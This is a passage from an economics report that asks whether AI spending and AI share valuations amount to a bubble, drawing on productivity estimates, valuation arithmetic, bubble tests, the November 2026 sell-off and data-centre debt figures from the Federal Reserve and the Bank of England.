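| 15% | 33% | 5.0% | 0.5 points |

The top row is Acemoglu's estimate, and the bottom row matches the BIS median. Reaching Goldman's 1 point a year would take about a 50 percent saving on a fifth of all tasks. Goldman's economists assumed that AI would keep improving and that firms throughout the economy would adopt it. Acemoglu expects firms to find AI worth using for only about one in four of the tasks it can do.

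Wachter and Wachter describe their lowest case as ten times larger than the task-based estimates, but the gap with the BIS median is smaller. Their 5.4 percent includes growth that comes simply from adding capital. Without that growth, a 1.93-fold rise in productivity in a sector that makes up 3.1 percent of the economy adds about 3 percent to total factor productivity over seven years, or 0.4 percentage points a year. The builders are therefore spending as though something close to the median forecast were true and they would collect all of the gain.

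Goldman's $8 trillion is harder to compare because it is a present value and covers only the extra income that goes to owners of capital in the United States. Suppose owners receive a third of any extra output, and investors discount that income at a rate 5 percentage points above its growth rate. Then $8 trillion is equivalent to $400 billion a year for owners, which would require $1.2 trillion a year of extra output, or just under 4 percent of US GDP. On the same assumptions, Goldman's range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion corresponds to gains of 2.3 to 9 percent. The eventual gains would have to be larger because they will take years to arrive.

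The estimate comes from an October 2025 note, "The AI Spending Boom Is Not Too Big". *Don't fear the AI bubble* (Edwards, 2025) quotes it. Goldman then put AI investment at less than 1 percent of US GDP, and it has since roughly doubled. According to investingLive, the $8 trillion leaves out profits earned across borders, new kinds of business and any breakthrough to human-level AI. Including foreign profits would be fair, since much of the spending also serves foreign customers.

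With a capture share of one fifth, users must gain 1.8 percent of world GDP to support the sales that the 2026 investment needs. At 0.5 points a year, that would take almost four years, which is within the life of most of the chips. For everything built through 2027, users must gain 4.9 percent, which would take about ten years, so the builders would need faster progress or a capture share closer to a half. Both calculations assume that the whole world gains as quickly as the United States, but the World Bank expects poorer countries to gain much less.

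If Acemoglu is right, the builders are in serious trouble. A worldwide gain of 0.66 percent would be worth about $760 billion a year and would take a decade to arrive. Even if users had all of it by 2028, suppliers would have to take about two thirds of the total benefit to reach $1.4 trillion of sales.

### Estimates that AI has overtaken

Acemoglu estimated cost savings from experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which workers using AI finished a typical one-hour task in about 45 minutes. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his inputs with data on how people were using Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. Both cover about the same range of work, which accounts for 18 to 20 percent of all wages, but the tasks in the Claude data took about six minutes instead of an hour.

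Acemoglu's estimate is roughly 19 percent of work, times the quarter of it worth automating, times a 14 percent saving, or 0.66 percent over ten years. With the Claude data, the calculation becomes 19 percent times a 90 percent saving, or 17 percent over the same period. *AI Economics* gives a similar figure, 1.8 percentage points a year, and reduces it to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after adjustments.

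The Claude figures probably overstate the saving, because people choose to use Claude for work it does well and the time spent in a conversation may not include checking the answer afterwards. Still, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 are now a poor guide to what AI can do. The assumption that only a quarter of suitable tasks are worth automating is also outdated, because AI work has become much cheaper. If cost were no longer an obstacle, Acemoglu's 14 percent saving would give a gain of about 2.7 percent, four times his estimate.

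Acemoglu also wrote in 2024 that AI would need to be much more reliable before it could help doctors with diagnosis and prescriptions. In October 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The trial is small and covers only a short list of creams and gels, and a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. But the state now accepts a use that Acemoglu considered some way off.

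His low estimate of the share of tasks has held up better, because that share depends on what firms do as well as on what AI can do. The St. Louis Fed found that there are still very few tasks where most of the people doing them use AI. He also told Lichtenberg that most studies test AI on easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. Very large gains, he said, would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly everything a person can.

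Hulten's theorem supports him on that last point. Once AI has cut the cost of a task by 90 percent, even a perfect model can save only the remaining 10 percent. Further gains must come from new tasks or new products. The World Bank adds that as automated work becomes cheaper, people spend more of their money on things that AI cannot yet do, where productivity grows slowly. Better models will therefore raise national productivity much faster if they extend AI to more kinds of work than if they only speed up what it already does.

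### What the productivity figures show

American productivity growth has picked up, but too early for AI to be the main cause. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculates that output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s and almost 3 percent between 1995 and 2004. The improvement began when AI investment was still small, around the time of a surge in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the improvement lasts.

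An extra 0.7 points a year for about four years adds up to nearly 3 percent. So even if AI had caused the entire improvement, American users would have gained well under half of the 8 percent they would need if they were the only customers.

Productivity growth has not risen further as AI has spread. Productivity grew by 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, and by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. AI investment roughly tripled over the same period. The lack of faster growth is weak evidence against a large effect from AI, because the productivity J-curve could be hiding some of the gains.

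Single quarters are a worse guide. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), the first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6 percent overall but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing.

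Some economists already see AI in the national figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Syverson's co-author on the J-curve, estimated productivity growth of 2.7 percent for 2025 and said that AI was starting to pay off. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm. The official figure turned out to be 2.2 percent. Alex Imas came round to a similar view in March 2026, after a large upward revision, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

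That revision is ambiguous evidence of AI's effect on productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had first estimated, while its estimate of output did not change. This raised average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. AI could have saved those hours, but any other cause of shorter hours would have had the same effect on the figures.

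Comparing industries should help to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Syverson finds that industries that use more AI have tended to contribute more to the rise in productivity growth, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because it uses little AI but improved a lot. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, though he warns against excluding an industry just because it doesn't fit the pattern. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly find that the countries best prepared for AI in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years. But their measure of preparedness includes digital infrastructure, skills and regulation, which could raise productivity without any AI.

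The clearest evidence of how AI affects productivity comes from studies of particular jobs. Customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 percent more productive, on average, when they had an AI assistant, according to the World Bank. Less experienced workers often gain the most, while some experts gain nothing or become slower. But these gains apply to only a small part of the working week. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for only 1.5 hours a week, and most had seen no effect on productivity. Most workers probably use AI less than that, but if all of them used it for 1.5 hours a week and got 50 percent more done in that time, national output would be about 1.9 percent higher.

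## Whether share prices can be called rational

Investors pay now for profits that may take many years to arrive, so weak productivity figures alone are not enough to show that AI shares are overpriced. Calling the prices a valuation bubble requires an estimate of what the expected profits are worth, and economists using the same facts can produce estimates several times higher or lower than one another's.

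### What goes into a share price

A share is worth the money its owner can expect from it, with later and riskier payments counting for less. If a company will pay D next year, its payments grow at a rate g every year after that, and investors require a yearly return of r, the share is worth

price = D ÷ (r − g).

A share that will pay a $4 dividend next year is worth $100 if the dividend grows 4 percent a year and investors require an 8 percent return. If the dividend grows 6 percent a year, the share is worth $200. Two analysts who disagree by 2 percentage points about growth can therefore disagree by a factor of two about the price.

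No company can outgrow the economy forever, so analysts usually assume some years of fast growth followed by ordinary growth. In this made-up example, profits grow by 20 percent a year for a while and then by 4 percent a year forever, and the company pays out everything it earns. The table gives the fair price as a multiple of the latest year's profit.

| Years of 20 percent growth | If investors require 8 percent | If investors require 9 percent |
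|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 21 |
| Five | 51 | 40 |
| Ten | 93 | 72 |

An analyst would call a price of 93 times profit fair if they expected ten good years, but a bubble if they expected only five. Raising the required return by one percentage point also lowers the fair price by 20 to 23 percent.

Eugene Fama, a Nobel prize-winning economist, concluded that any test of whether the market prices shares correctly also tests the analyst's own model of the returns that investors require. If shares look 50 percent too expensive, either the market or the model may be wrong. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, accept that claims about an AI bubble are subject to this "joint-test problem". In Pástor and Veronesi's model, for example, share prices collapse when the required return rises, and an analyst who assumed a constant return would see a bubble bursting.

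A share price can exceed the value of expected profits without investors making a mistake. Suppose a share is worth $100 for its expected profits but sells for $150 because buyers expect to resell it for more. Each year, there is a one-in-five chance that the extra amount vanishes. If investors require a 5 percent return, the extra $50 must be worth $52.50 on average after a year. Because it has only a four-in-five chance of surviving, it must grow to about $66 if it does, and by the same 31 percent in every later year that it survives. Buyers who understand this still earn a fair return on average. Economists call this a rational bubble, but it is still a valuation bubble because the company's expected profits do not justify the extra $50.

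Disagreement can also keep prices too high. To profit from a fall, someone who thinks a share is overpriced has to borrow it and sell it, which costs money and brings heavy losses if the price rises first. Wang and Chen explain that when pessimists stay out for that reason, optimists set the price.

### Price-earnings ratios and unusually high profits

The usual shortcut for judging share prices is the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. The economist Robert Shiller's version divides the price by average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. In his data for large American companies, the ratio was about 33 in September 1929, before the Wall Street crash, about 44 in December 1999, near the dot-com peak, and about 40 in the autumn of 2025.

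Shiller averages profits over ten years because a single good year can make an expensive share look cheap. If a company normally earns $5 a share and its shares sell for $150, the ratio is 30. If a shortage doubles its profits to $10 a share, the ratio drops to 15, though the price is the same and the shortage will end. Chipmakers are in roughly this position. Wang and Chen note that customers may order more chips than they need during a shortage, which raises sales only temporarily.

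Accounting rules add to the effect during an investment boom. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $60 billion for chips that cost the supplier $24 billion to make, and the chips never earn anything. The supplier reports $36 billion of profit immediately, while the hyperscaler spreads its cost over six years at $10 billion a year. Together they report a $26 billion profit in the first year, then a $10 billion loss in each of the next five, and end up $24 billion worse off. As long as purchases grow quickly, the profit on new chips outweighs the depreciation on old ones. This matters for the whole market because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

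Shiller's ratio has the opposite fault, making a company whose growth will last look too expensive. If profits have grown by 20 percent a year for ten years, their average is only half of the latest figure, so a company priced at 30 times its current profit has a Shiller ratio of about 60. With growth of 4 percent, the ratio would be about 36. Relying on the ordinary ratio means assuming that today's profits will last, while relying on Shiller's means assuming that they will fall back towards their average. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether AI spending continues.

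### What happened after earlier price rises

One way around the problem is to ignore fair value and look at what usually follows a steep rise. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) examines American industries since 1926 and finds 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, the shares fell by 40 percent or more within the next two years.

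A crash was therefore slightly more likely than not, but a sharp rise did not reliably predict low returns on average, because prices kept climbing in many of the other cases. An investor in all 40 cases would break even if shares lost 40 percent in 21 of them and gained an average of 44 percent in the other 19. The finding partly supports Fama, because an investor who sold after every steep rise would have gained little. It also gives regulators and lenders a reason to worry, since they suffer from a crash and get nothing extra from a boom.

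Greenwood and his colleagues could predict crashes better when they added other signs, such as volatile prices and companies issuing many new shares. Share issues have risen sharply in 2026. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks for four signs of a bubble: high valuations, investors who believe there is a bubble, new money entering the market, and companies selling shares. In January he saw the first three but said there was no AI bubble, because executives, whom he regards as the "smart money", were still buying back their companies' shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that Lamont saw all four by November.

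Lamont calculates that American companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back in the year to 12 November. The year before, they bought back $69 billion more than they issued. He puts the $2.4 trillion at 3.1 percent of the market's value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. But $2.2 trillion of it is SpaceX, which listed in June and which he counts at its full market value. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the market's value.

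The seven largest technology companies issued a net $276 billion, so all other companies apart from SpaceX must have bought back about $84 billion. If executives everywhere thought shares were overpriced, sales would be more widespread. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, which is that companies building data centres need money. Meta, for example, plans to raise nearly $98 billion from new shares for its AI spending. Lamont says both explanations could be true, and a company that could have borrowed may well choose to sell shares instead because it considers them expensive.

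### Statistical tests for explosive prices

Other tests look for a particular pattern in the prices themselves. In an ordinary market, a large gain last month says little about next month. In an explosive one, the further a price has risen, the faster it tends to go on rising. The economist Peter Phillips and his colleagues test for this with an equation which, in its simplest form, is

change in y = α + β × (previous value of y) + random movement,

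where y is a share price or a valuation ratio, usually in logarithms. If β is zero, the price wanders at random, and if β is above zero, it is explosive. Suppose shares are 20 percent above their usual ratio to profits and β is 0.05 a month. On average they will be 21 percent above it next month and about 36 percent above it after a year. The test repeats the calculation for many starting and ending dates, so it can estimate when an explosive period began. It must then set a higher bar for β, because a search through enough periods will find an apparent explosion by luck.

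Phillips and his colleagues applied the method to the Nasdaq's rise in the 1990s. With AI shares, a positive result would be hard to interpret because some of the underlying businesses are growing explosively too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, so a share price that followed its revenue exactly would also test positive. Testing the ratio of price to revenue removes only part of the difficulty, because that ratio should also jump when investors have good reason to expect faster growth.

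The log-periodic power law, a method from physics, fits share prices to a curve that rises faster and faster, with increasingly frequent swings, as it approaches a critical date. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, enough to fit many price histories, and the results can change with the dates the analyst chooses.

Wang and Chen propose combining these price tests with estimates of fair value, measures of hype and calculations of whether data centres will repay their cost. They would apply the combination separately to chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre developers, AI developers and application companies. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", strongest among private AI developers, thinly profitable application companies and speculative data-centre projects. However, their paper reviews other research and designs a study but does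 not carry it out. Their conclusion is an informed judgement, because the concentration of bubbles in those places is one of the hypotheses they want to test.

### A bubble index built from *The Economist*

Grotteria and Othen (2026), of London Business School and Cambridge, put the probability that AI is in a financial bubble at 97 percent in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. They used a language model to process about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. The model identified 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance and scored each for signs such as speculative stories, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. They then compared the scores with 22 past bubbles in ten countries and calculated a reading for September 2026.

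Only one of the study's models gives the 97 percent figure. Two others give about 40 percent, as Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports. The models use the same inputs, so the difference comes from how each one weighs them. Forty percent is still far above the historical average, but it would mean that a bubble is less likely than not.

Financial journalists also worry too much. On average, their coverage implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, when the true frequency was 5.7 percent, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The researchers sensibly correct for this by asking whether journalists are more worried than usual. The index reduces errors in forecasting the Nasdaq's return over the next year by 11 percent, which is useful to an investor but much too small an improvement to support near-certainty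 about a bubble. The index also measures alarm, and the size of AI spending may alarm journalists whether or not share prices are too high.

### Why lenders and shareholders seem to disagree

Lenders and shareholders both have money at stake in a company's future, so economists can compare the prices they set. In their January BIS bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues looked at private credit, lending by investment funds instead of banks. AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. The loans were similar in length, at just under five years, and lenders asked for collateral about equally often. Lenders therefore treated AI companies as average risks, while share prices implied exceptionally large profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

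There is another possibility, because lenders receive only what they are owed, however well a company does. Suppose two companies each owe $110 million, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing and leaving $40 million for its lenders. The ordinary company has a 90 percent chance of being worth $250 million. The AI company has a 70 percent chance of being worth $250 million and a 20 percent chance of being worth $1.5 billion.

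| | Ordinary company | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Average repayment to lenders | $103 million | $103 million |
| Average left for shareholders | $126 million | $376 million |

Both companies should pay the same interest rate, even though the AI company's shares are worth three times as much. Share prices can therefore be correct even when loan rates are equal, provided that the AI company has a real chance of great success.

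The comparison also involves different companies. The loans went to businesses that the data firm PitchBook classes as AI, big data or cloud technology. Private credit funds lend mostly to small and medium-sized borrowers, while the high share prices belong mainly to giants such as Nvidia. An average private loan is not necessarily safe, either. If lenders recover half their money from borrowers that default, a margin of 6.2 points would cover the losses if up to about 12 percent of borrowers defaulted each year. The bulletin's figures are a reason to look closely at both markets, but they do not show which market's prices are wrong.

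### Furman's case for caution

Jason Furman's argument about customers who switch between AI models gives a reason to expect a bubble, but his experience with Tesla keeps him from insisting that there is one. He told Krugman in their November conversation that he had decided in April 2017 that Tesla's shares were in a bubble. Tesla's market value had just passed those of Ford and General Motors, although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year and they made around 10 million. The shares have since risen by about 2,000 percent, so they would have to fall by more than 95 percent to return to the price he thought absurd.

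Furman's Tesla story is a good warning against betting on a belief that shares are in a bubble, but it is weaker evidence that the 2017 price was right. A 2,000 percent rise turns each dollar into $21. If investors in 2017 had a 10 percent chance of that result and would otherwise lose everything, each dollar of shares was worth $2.10, ignoring the delay. With a 2 percent chance, it was worth 42 cents, and buyers were paying more than double the fair price. The same rise could have followed in either case. Furman also remembers Tesla because it did so well, and a list of every company that looked overpriced in 2017 would include many that he was right to doubt.

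His other reason is what he calls "small probabilities of infinity". Anthropic would not need a very high chance of taking over much of the world economy to justify its valuation. Suppose investors value the company at $1.5 trillion and expect it to be worth nothing unless it succeeds on an enormous scale. The table shows the chance of success that would make that price fair. The yearly profits are based on the successful company being worth 25 times its profit.

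| Value today of an enormous success | Yearly profit it implies | Profit as a share of world GDP | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 0.3% | 15% |
| $30 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 1% | 5% |
| $150 trillion | $6 trillion | 5% | 1% |

A 5 percent chance of earning 1 percent of world GDP is not obviously ridiculous for a company whose sales have grown so fast. But if the $30 trillion arrived only after ten years and investors required a 10 percent annual return, it would be worth $11.6 trillion today, and the chance needed to justify the share price would rise from 5 to 13 percent.

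This argument can be used to defend almost any price. If someone objects that $1.5 trillion is too much, a defender can assume a larger success. Nobody can measure whether the chance of success is 5 percent or 1 percent, because the event would happen at most once. If the chance of the $30 trillion success were 1 percent, the company would be worth $300 billion, a fifth of its price. Enormous success might also bring taxes or regulation that kept shareholders from collecting the full amount.

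Rivals' share prices can each look reasonable but be too high in total, because the rivals cannot all win. Suppose there is one prize of $30 trillion and a 10 percent chance that any company wins it. All the competitors together are then worth $3 trillion. If investors value each of five competitors at $1.5 trillion, they are paying $7.5 trillion, two and a half times what the companies are worth. Each valuation would be justified by a 5 percent chance of winning, which sounds modest, but all five together would require a 25 percent chance that one of them wins. Adding up the valuations is therefore a better check than examining one company at a time, though it is difficult because the share prices of companies like Alphabet and Microsoft also include large older businesses.

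Furman keeps his savings in a global share fund, which protects him from choosing the wrong winner but not from a market in which investors have priced several companies as if each would win. His argument also does little to justify spending on data centres. Their chips last about six years, and the owners must recover the cost from ordinary customers within that time, so a small chance of extraordinary profits in the 2040s will not repay them.

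### How economists and investors divide

Few economists who have given an opinion are certain. Lamont puts the chance that the American stock market is in an AI bubble at 70 percent, and says the market "might be overvalued, but it is not absurdly overvalued". His case for overvaluation strengthened during 2026 because long-term interest rates, after inflation, rose by about 1 percentage point. Bernstein says "probably", while Furman would not be surprised by a bubble and would not argue strongly against one.

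Krugman says he is surprisingly uncertain. He finds the valuations hard to understand, but he does not see the popular excitement of earlier bubbles, when bars showed financial news instead of sport and television had programmes about reselling houses. Lamont, by contrast, thinks investors' beliefs already look like those of a bubble. Both could be right if the enthusiasm is mostly among professionals and executives. Krugman suggests, half seriously, that the boom may be a midlife crisis among technology billionaires who want to repeat their early success.

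Surveys reach more people, but they have mostly asked about risk. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls more than 40 finance professors. In the autumn it asked whether the AI boom had left share prices and the wider economy much more dependent on one "concentrated source of tail risk", according to the Clark Center's *Finance Panel*. A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* published some of the answers:

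| Panellist | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loretta Mester, University of Pennsylvania | Agree | Hyperscalers dominate share indices and have taken on more debt |
| Steve Kaplan, Chicago Booth | Agree | The risk has probably grown, but the expected benefits are very high |
| John Cochrane, Stanford | Disagree | There is a big bet, as in 1999, but wars and financial crises are more dangerous because they hit many industries |

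Respondents could agree with the statement without believing there is a bubble. Kaplan agreed, but he thinks the balance of risk and return is "extremely favorable", which is close to saying that the shares are worth buying. Cochrane disagreed with the statement while comparing AI to the internet in 1999, the year before share prices collapsed.

Investors' worries have changed. They first feared that AI would not work well enough, and then, early in 2026, that it worked so well that it would destroy software companies, as Duncan Weldon recounts in the Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026). By September they were worried about high valuations and dependence on a few companies. Weldon finds some of the assumptions behind SpaceX's share price "little short of heroic".

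Macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey of 30 November expect growth to continue, Econbrowser reports. Their most common answer for the start of the next American recession was 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. A recession caused by AI could still be unlikely in any given year. If the chance of a recession in 2027 were 10 percent, and the chance that AI would be the cause were 40 percent, the chance of an AI recession that year would be 4 percent. The respondents were also forecasting spending, which could collapse even if share prices had been rational.

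Professional investors have been more nervous. *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 34 percent of fund managers in Bank of America's November poll named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk. The share who held more technology stock than usual, minus the share who held less, fell from 37 to 12 percentage points in a month, the largest such drop since 2006. Fund managers have a reason to sell early even if they think prices are fair, since their clients may leave after a few bad months.

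### The November sell-off and Anthropic's listing

AI shares fell heavily in November. On the 5th, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq entered a "correction", a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent high. Investors feared that gains for the Democrats would slow the construction of data centres, according to *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026). *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Associated Press, 2026) describes further losses on the 16th.

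The worst day was Friday 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row, and the Nasdaq fell 5.28 percent, wiping out its gains for the year. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 14 percent that day. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly more than 20 percent below its recent high. The bank BNP Paribas saw "panic selling" (Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026). A week later Nvidia was about 48 percent below its peak, according to CFi.CN.

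People who believe in a bubble would expect a fall of this size, but it could have other causes. If voters have made it harder to build data centres, chipmakers will sell fewer chips, and their shares should be worth less. In the earlier example, a 1-point rise in the required return cut prices by 20 to 23 percent. Interest rates rose by about that much over the whole of 2026, but that does not explain why the selling came in November. In Zeira's model, prices fall sharply when growth stops, even though no one has made a mistake.

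The sell-off is still some evidence of a bubble. If such a fall is three times as likely in a bubble as in a fairly priced market, someone who put the chance of a bubble at 50 percent before November should now put it at 75 percent. If the fall is only one and a half times as likely, the figure is 60 percent. A recovery in prices would likewise be only modest evidence against a bubble. The Nasdaq has returned to its early January level, so its price-earnings ratio is lower than it was then, unless profits have fallen.

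A successful Anthropic listing would be equally uncertain evidence of a bubble. Lamont said on 18 November that such a listing was one of the developments that would make him sure there was a bubble, because it would show that investors were eager to buy. But a sound company at a fair price should also find buyers. SpaceX listed successfully in June, and economists still disagree about whether its price makes sense.

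A valuation of $1.5 trillion would be about 22 times Anthropic's yearly sales at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. If sales grew fivefold and the company kept a fifth of them as profit, the same valuation would be 22 times profit, which is ordinary for a large company. That growth would take just over a year at the third quarter's pace of 47 percent a quarter, but almost three years at 15 percent. A price war could also prevent the company from ever keeping a fifth of its sales as profit.

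## How the spending is financed, and what that shows

Shareholders bear the losses when share prices fall, but if data centres turn out to be worth less than they cost, the banks, insurers and other lenders that helped pay for them could also lose money. Until recently these lenders had little at stake, because the largest builders paid for most of their equipment out of profits. In their January BIS bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues found that these companies had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American firms.

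### From profits to borrowing

Operating cash flow is the money a company collects from its customers minus its running costs, before it buys any equipment. The five largest builders' capital spending was about $97 billion in 2020, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 it will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. The companies would have to cover the difference from savings, new shares or loans.

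In a hypothetical example, a data centre costs $100 billion and will turn out to be worth either $140 billion or $60 billion. If its owner pays for it all, the owner gains or loses $40 billion. If a separate company owns it, with $20 billion from shareholders and $80 billion from lenders, the good outcome leaves the shareholders with $60 billion, ignoring interest, which is three times what they put in. In the bad outcome, the shareholders lose their entire $20 billion and the lenders lose another $20 billion. The total gain or loss is $40 billion under either arrangement, so debt does not turn a good project into a bad one. But it exposes lenders to losses when they would not have shared in the gains, and they may respond to those losses by refusing to lend to other borrowers.

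### Bonds, leases, private credit and separate companies

The simplest way to borrow is to sell bonds. A hyperscaler's bondholders have a claim on the whole company, so Microsoft, for example, can repay them with revenue from its office software even if its AI business fails.

When a hyperscaler leases a data centre, a property developer borrows the money to build it, and the hyperscaler promises to pay rent for years. Lenders are willing to lend to a little-known developer because its tenant is one of the richest companies in the world. The hyperscaler does not record the lease as debt until the lease begins, which may be years after signing.

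Private credit funds negotiate directly with the borrower and usually keep the loan until it is repaid. According to the January bulletin, the average private loan to an AI company was $169 million, almost twice the average for other borrowers. Outstanding private loans to AI companies totaled over $200 billion, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that they could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Most of these funds lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, so investors who panic cannot easily force them to sell.

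Companies can also set up a separate company to own a single project and borrow against it. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a campus Meta is developing in Louisiana. Under the deal Meta announced in October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the separate company and Meta owns 20 percent. The buildings, power supply and cooling cost about $27 billion, and bond investors led by Pimco supply most of the money. Meta rents the campus under an initial lease of only four years, with options to renew. But for the first 16 years it also guarantees part of the campus's value, up to a cap, in case it leaves.

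A simplified example shows who would bear a loss under a deal of this kind. Suppose the separate company still owes its lenders $7 billion when the tenant leaves, the campus sells for $4 billion, and the tenant's guarantee is capped at $2 billion. The tenant pays $2 billion, the lenders get back $6 billion and lose $1 billion, and the owners get nothing from the sale. If the tenant had borrowed the $7 billion itself, it would have had to cover the whole $3 billion shortfall.

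The tenant has therefore passed a third of the shortfall to the lenders. They will want a higher interest rate in return, and the rent has to cover that interest. Meta's willingness to pay for a way out is a small sign that it is unsure how long it will need the campus, but it may equally have wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that such deals can leave the data centre with heavy debt while the hyperscaler's reported debt stays low.

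### How much the builders owe

The Federal Reserve examined data-centre debt closely for the first time in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), new borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion borrowed in all of 2023. The Fed puts the total outstanding debt above $1.1 trillion, not counting much of the private lending.

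The Bank of England published its own figures two weeks later. It expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also estimates hyperscalers' "potential exposure", which adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans to their existing debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

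| What the figure covers | Amount | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing, October 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| AI-related bonds sold by hyperscalers, all of 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bank of England |
| Bonds sold by AI firms, 2025 | $243 billion, up from $79 billion in 2023 | OECD, cited by the BIS |
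| Private credit loans to AI-related firms, 2025 | About $200 billion | BIS |
| Recorded debt of seven large technology firms, for any purpose | About $800 billion | Federal Reserve |
| The same firms' future leases, guarantees and purchase contracts | Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Hyperscalers' debt and commitments together | Just over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count many debts twice. Their definitions also differ. The Fed's $680 billion includes bonds that companies sell only to large institutions but excludes some direct private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

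The same differences explain two percentages that seem to conflict. The Fed finds that advanced computing accounts for about 31 percent of this year's borrowing by financially strong companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023, while the Bank of England's figure is about 8 percent. The Bank counts only hyperscalers' borrowing and measures it against a worldwide total of about $3.8 trillion. The Fed counts more borrowers, and its total, which excludes financial companies, is at most about $2.2 trillion.

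The $3 trillion in commitments by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle needs the most careful interpretation. Over $1 trillion is for leases that have not started, and over $2 trillion is for guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. The Fed adds up these commitments without discounting them and warns against comparing them directly with debt. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for ten years counts as $10 billion, although at 5 percent interest it is worth only $7.7 billion today. The company also gets computing capacity in return, and it may never have to pay on a guarantee. But the contracts weaken one of the defenders' better arguments, that the builders can slow down if revenue disappoints, because they limit the builders' ability to do so.

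The Fed found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies involved in this lending. This exposure is the amount at stake, not a forecast of losses, and the Fed still describes the banking system as sound, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The riskier debt is held outside these banks, by high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms). Fed governor Michael Barr warned that such complexity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reports.

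Some of those lenders are already under strain. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, notes that the prices of business development companies have fallen, investors are taking money out, and funds are limiting withdrawals. But it also notes that total American business debt is still slowly shrinking relative to GDP, though it remains high by historical standards. AI companies are borrowing heavily while other companies, on balance, are not.

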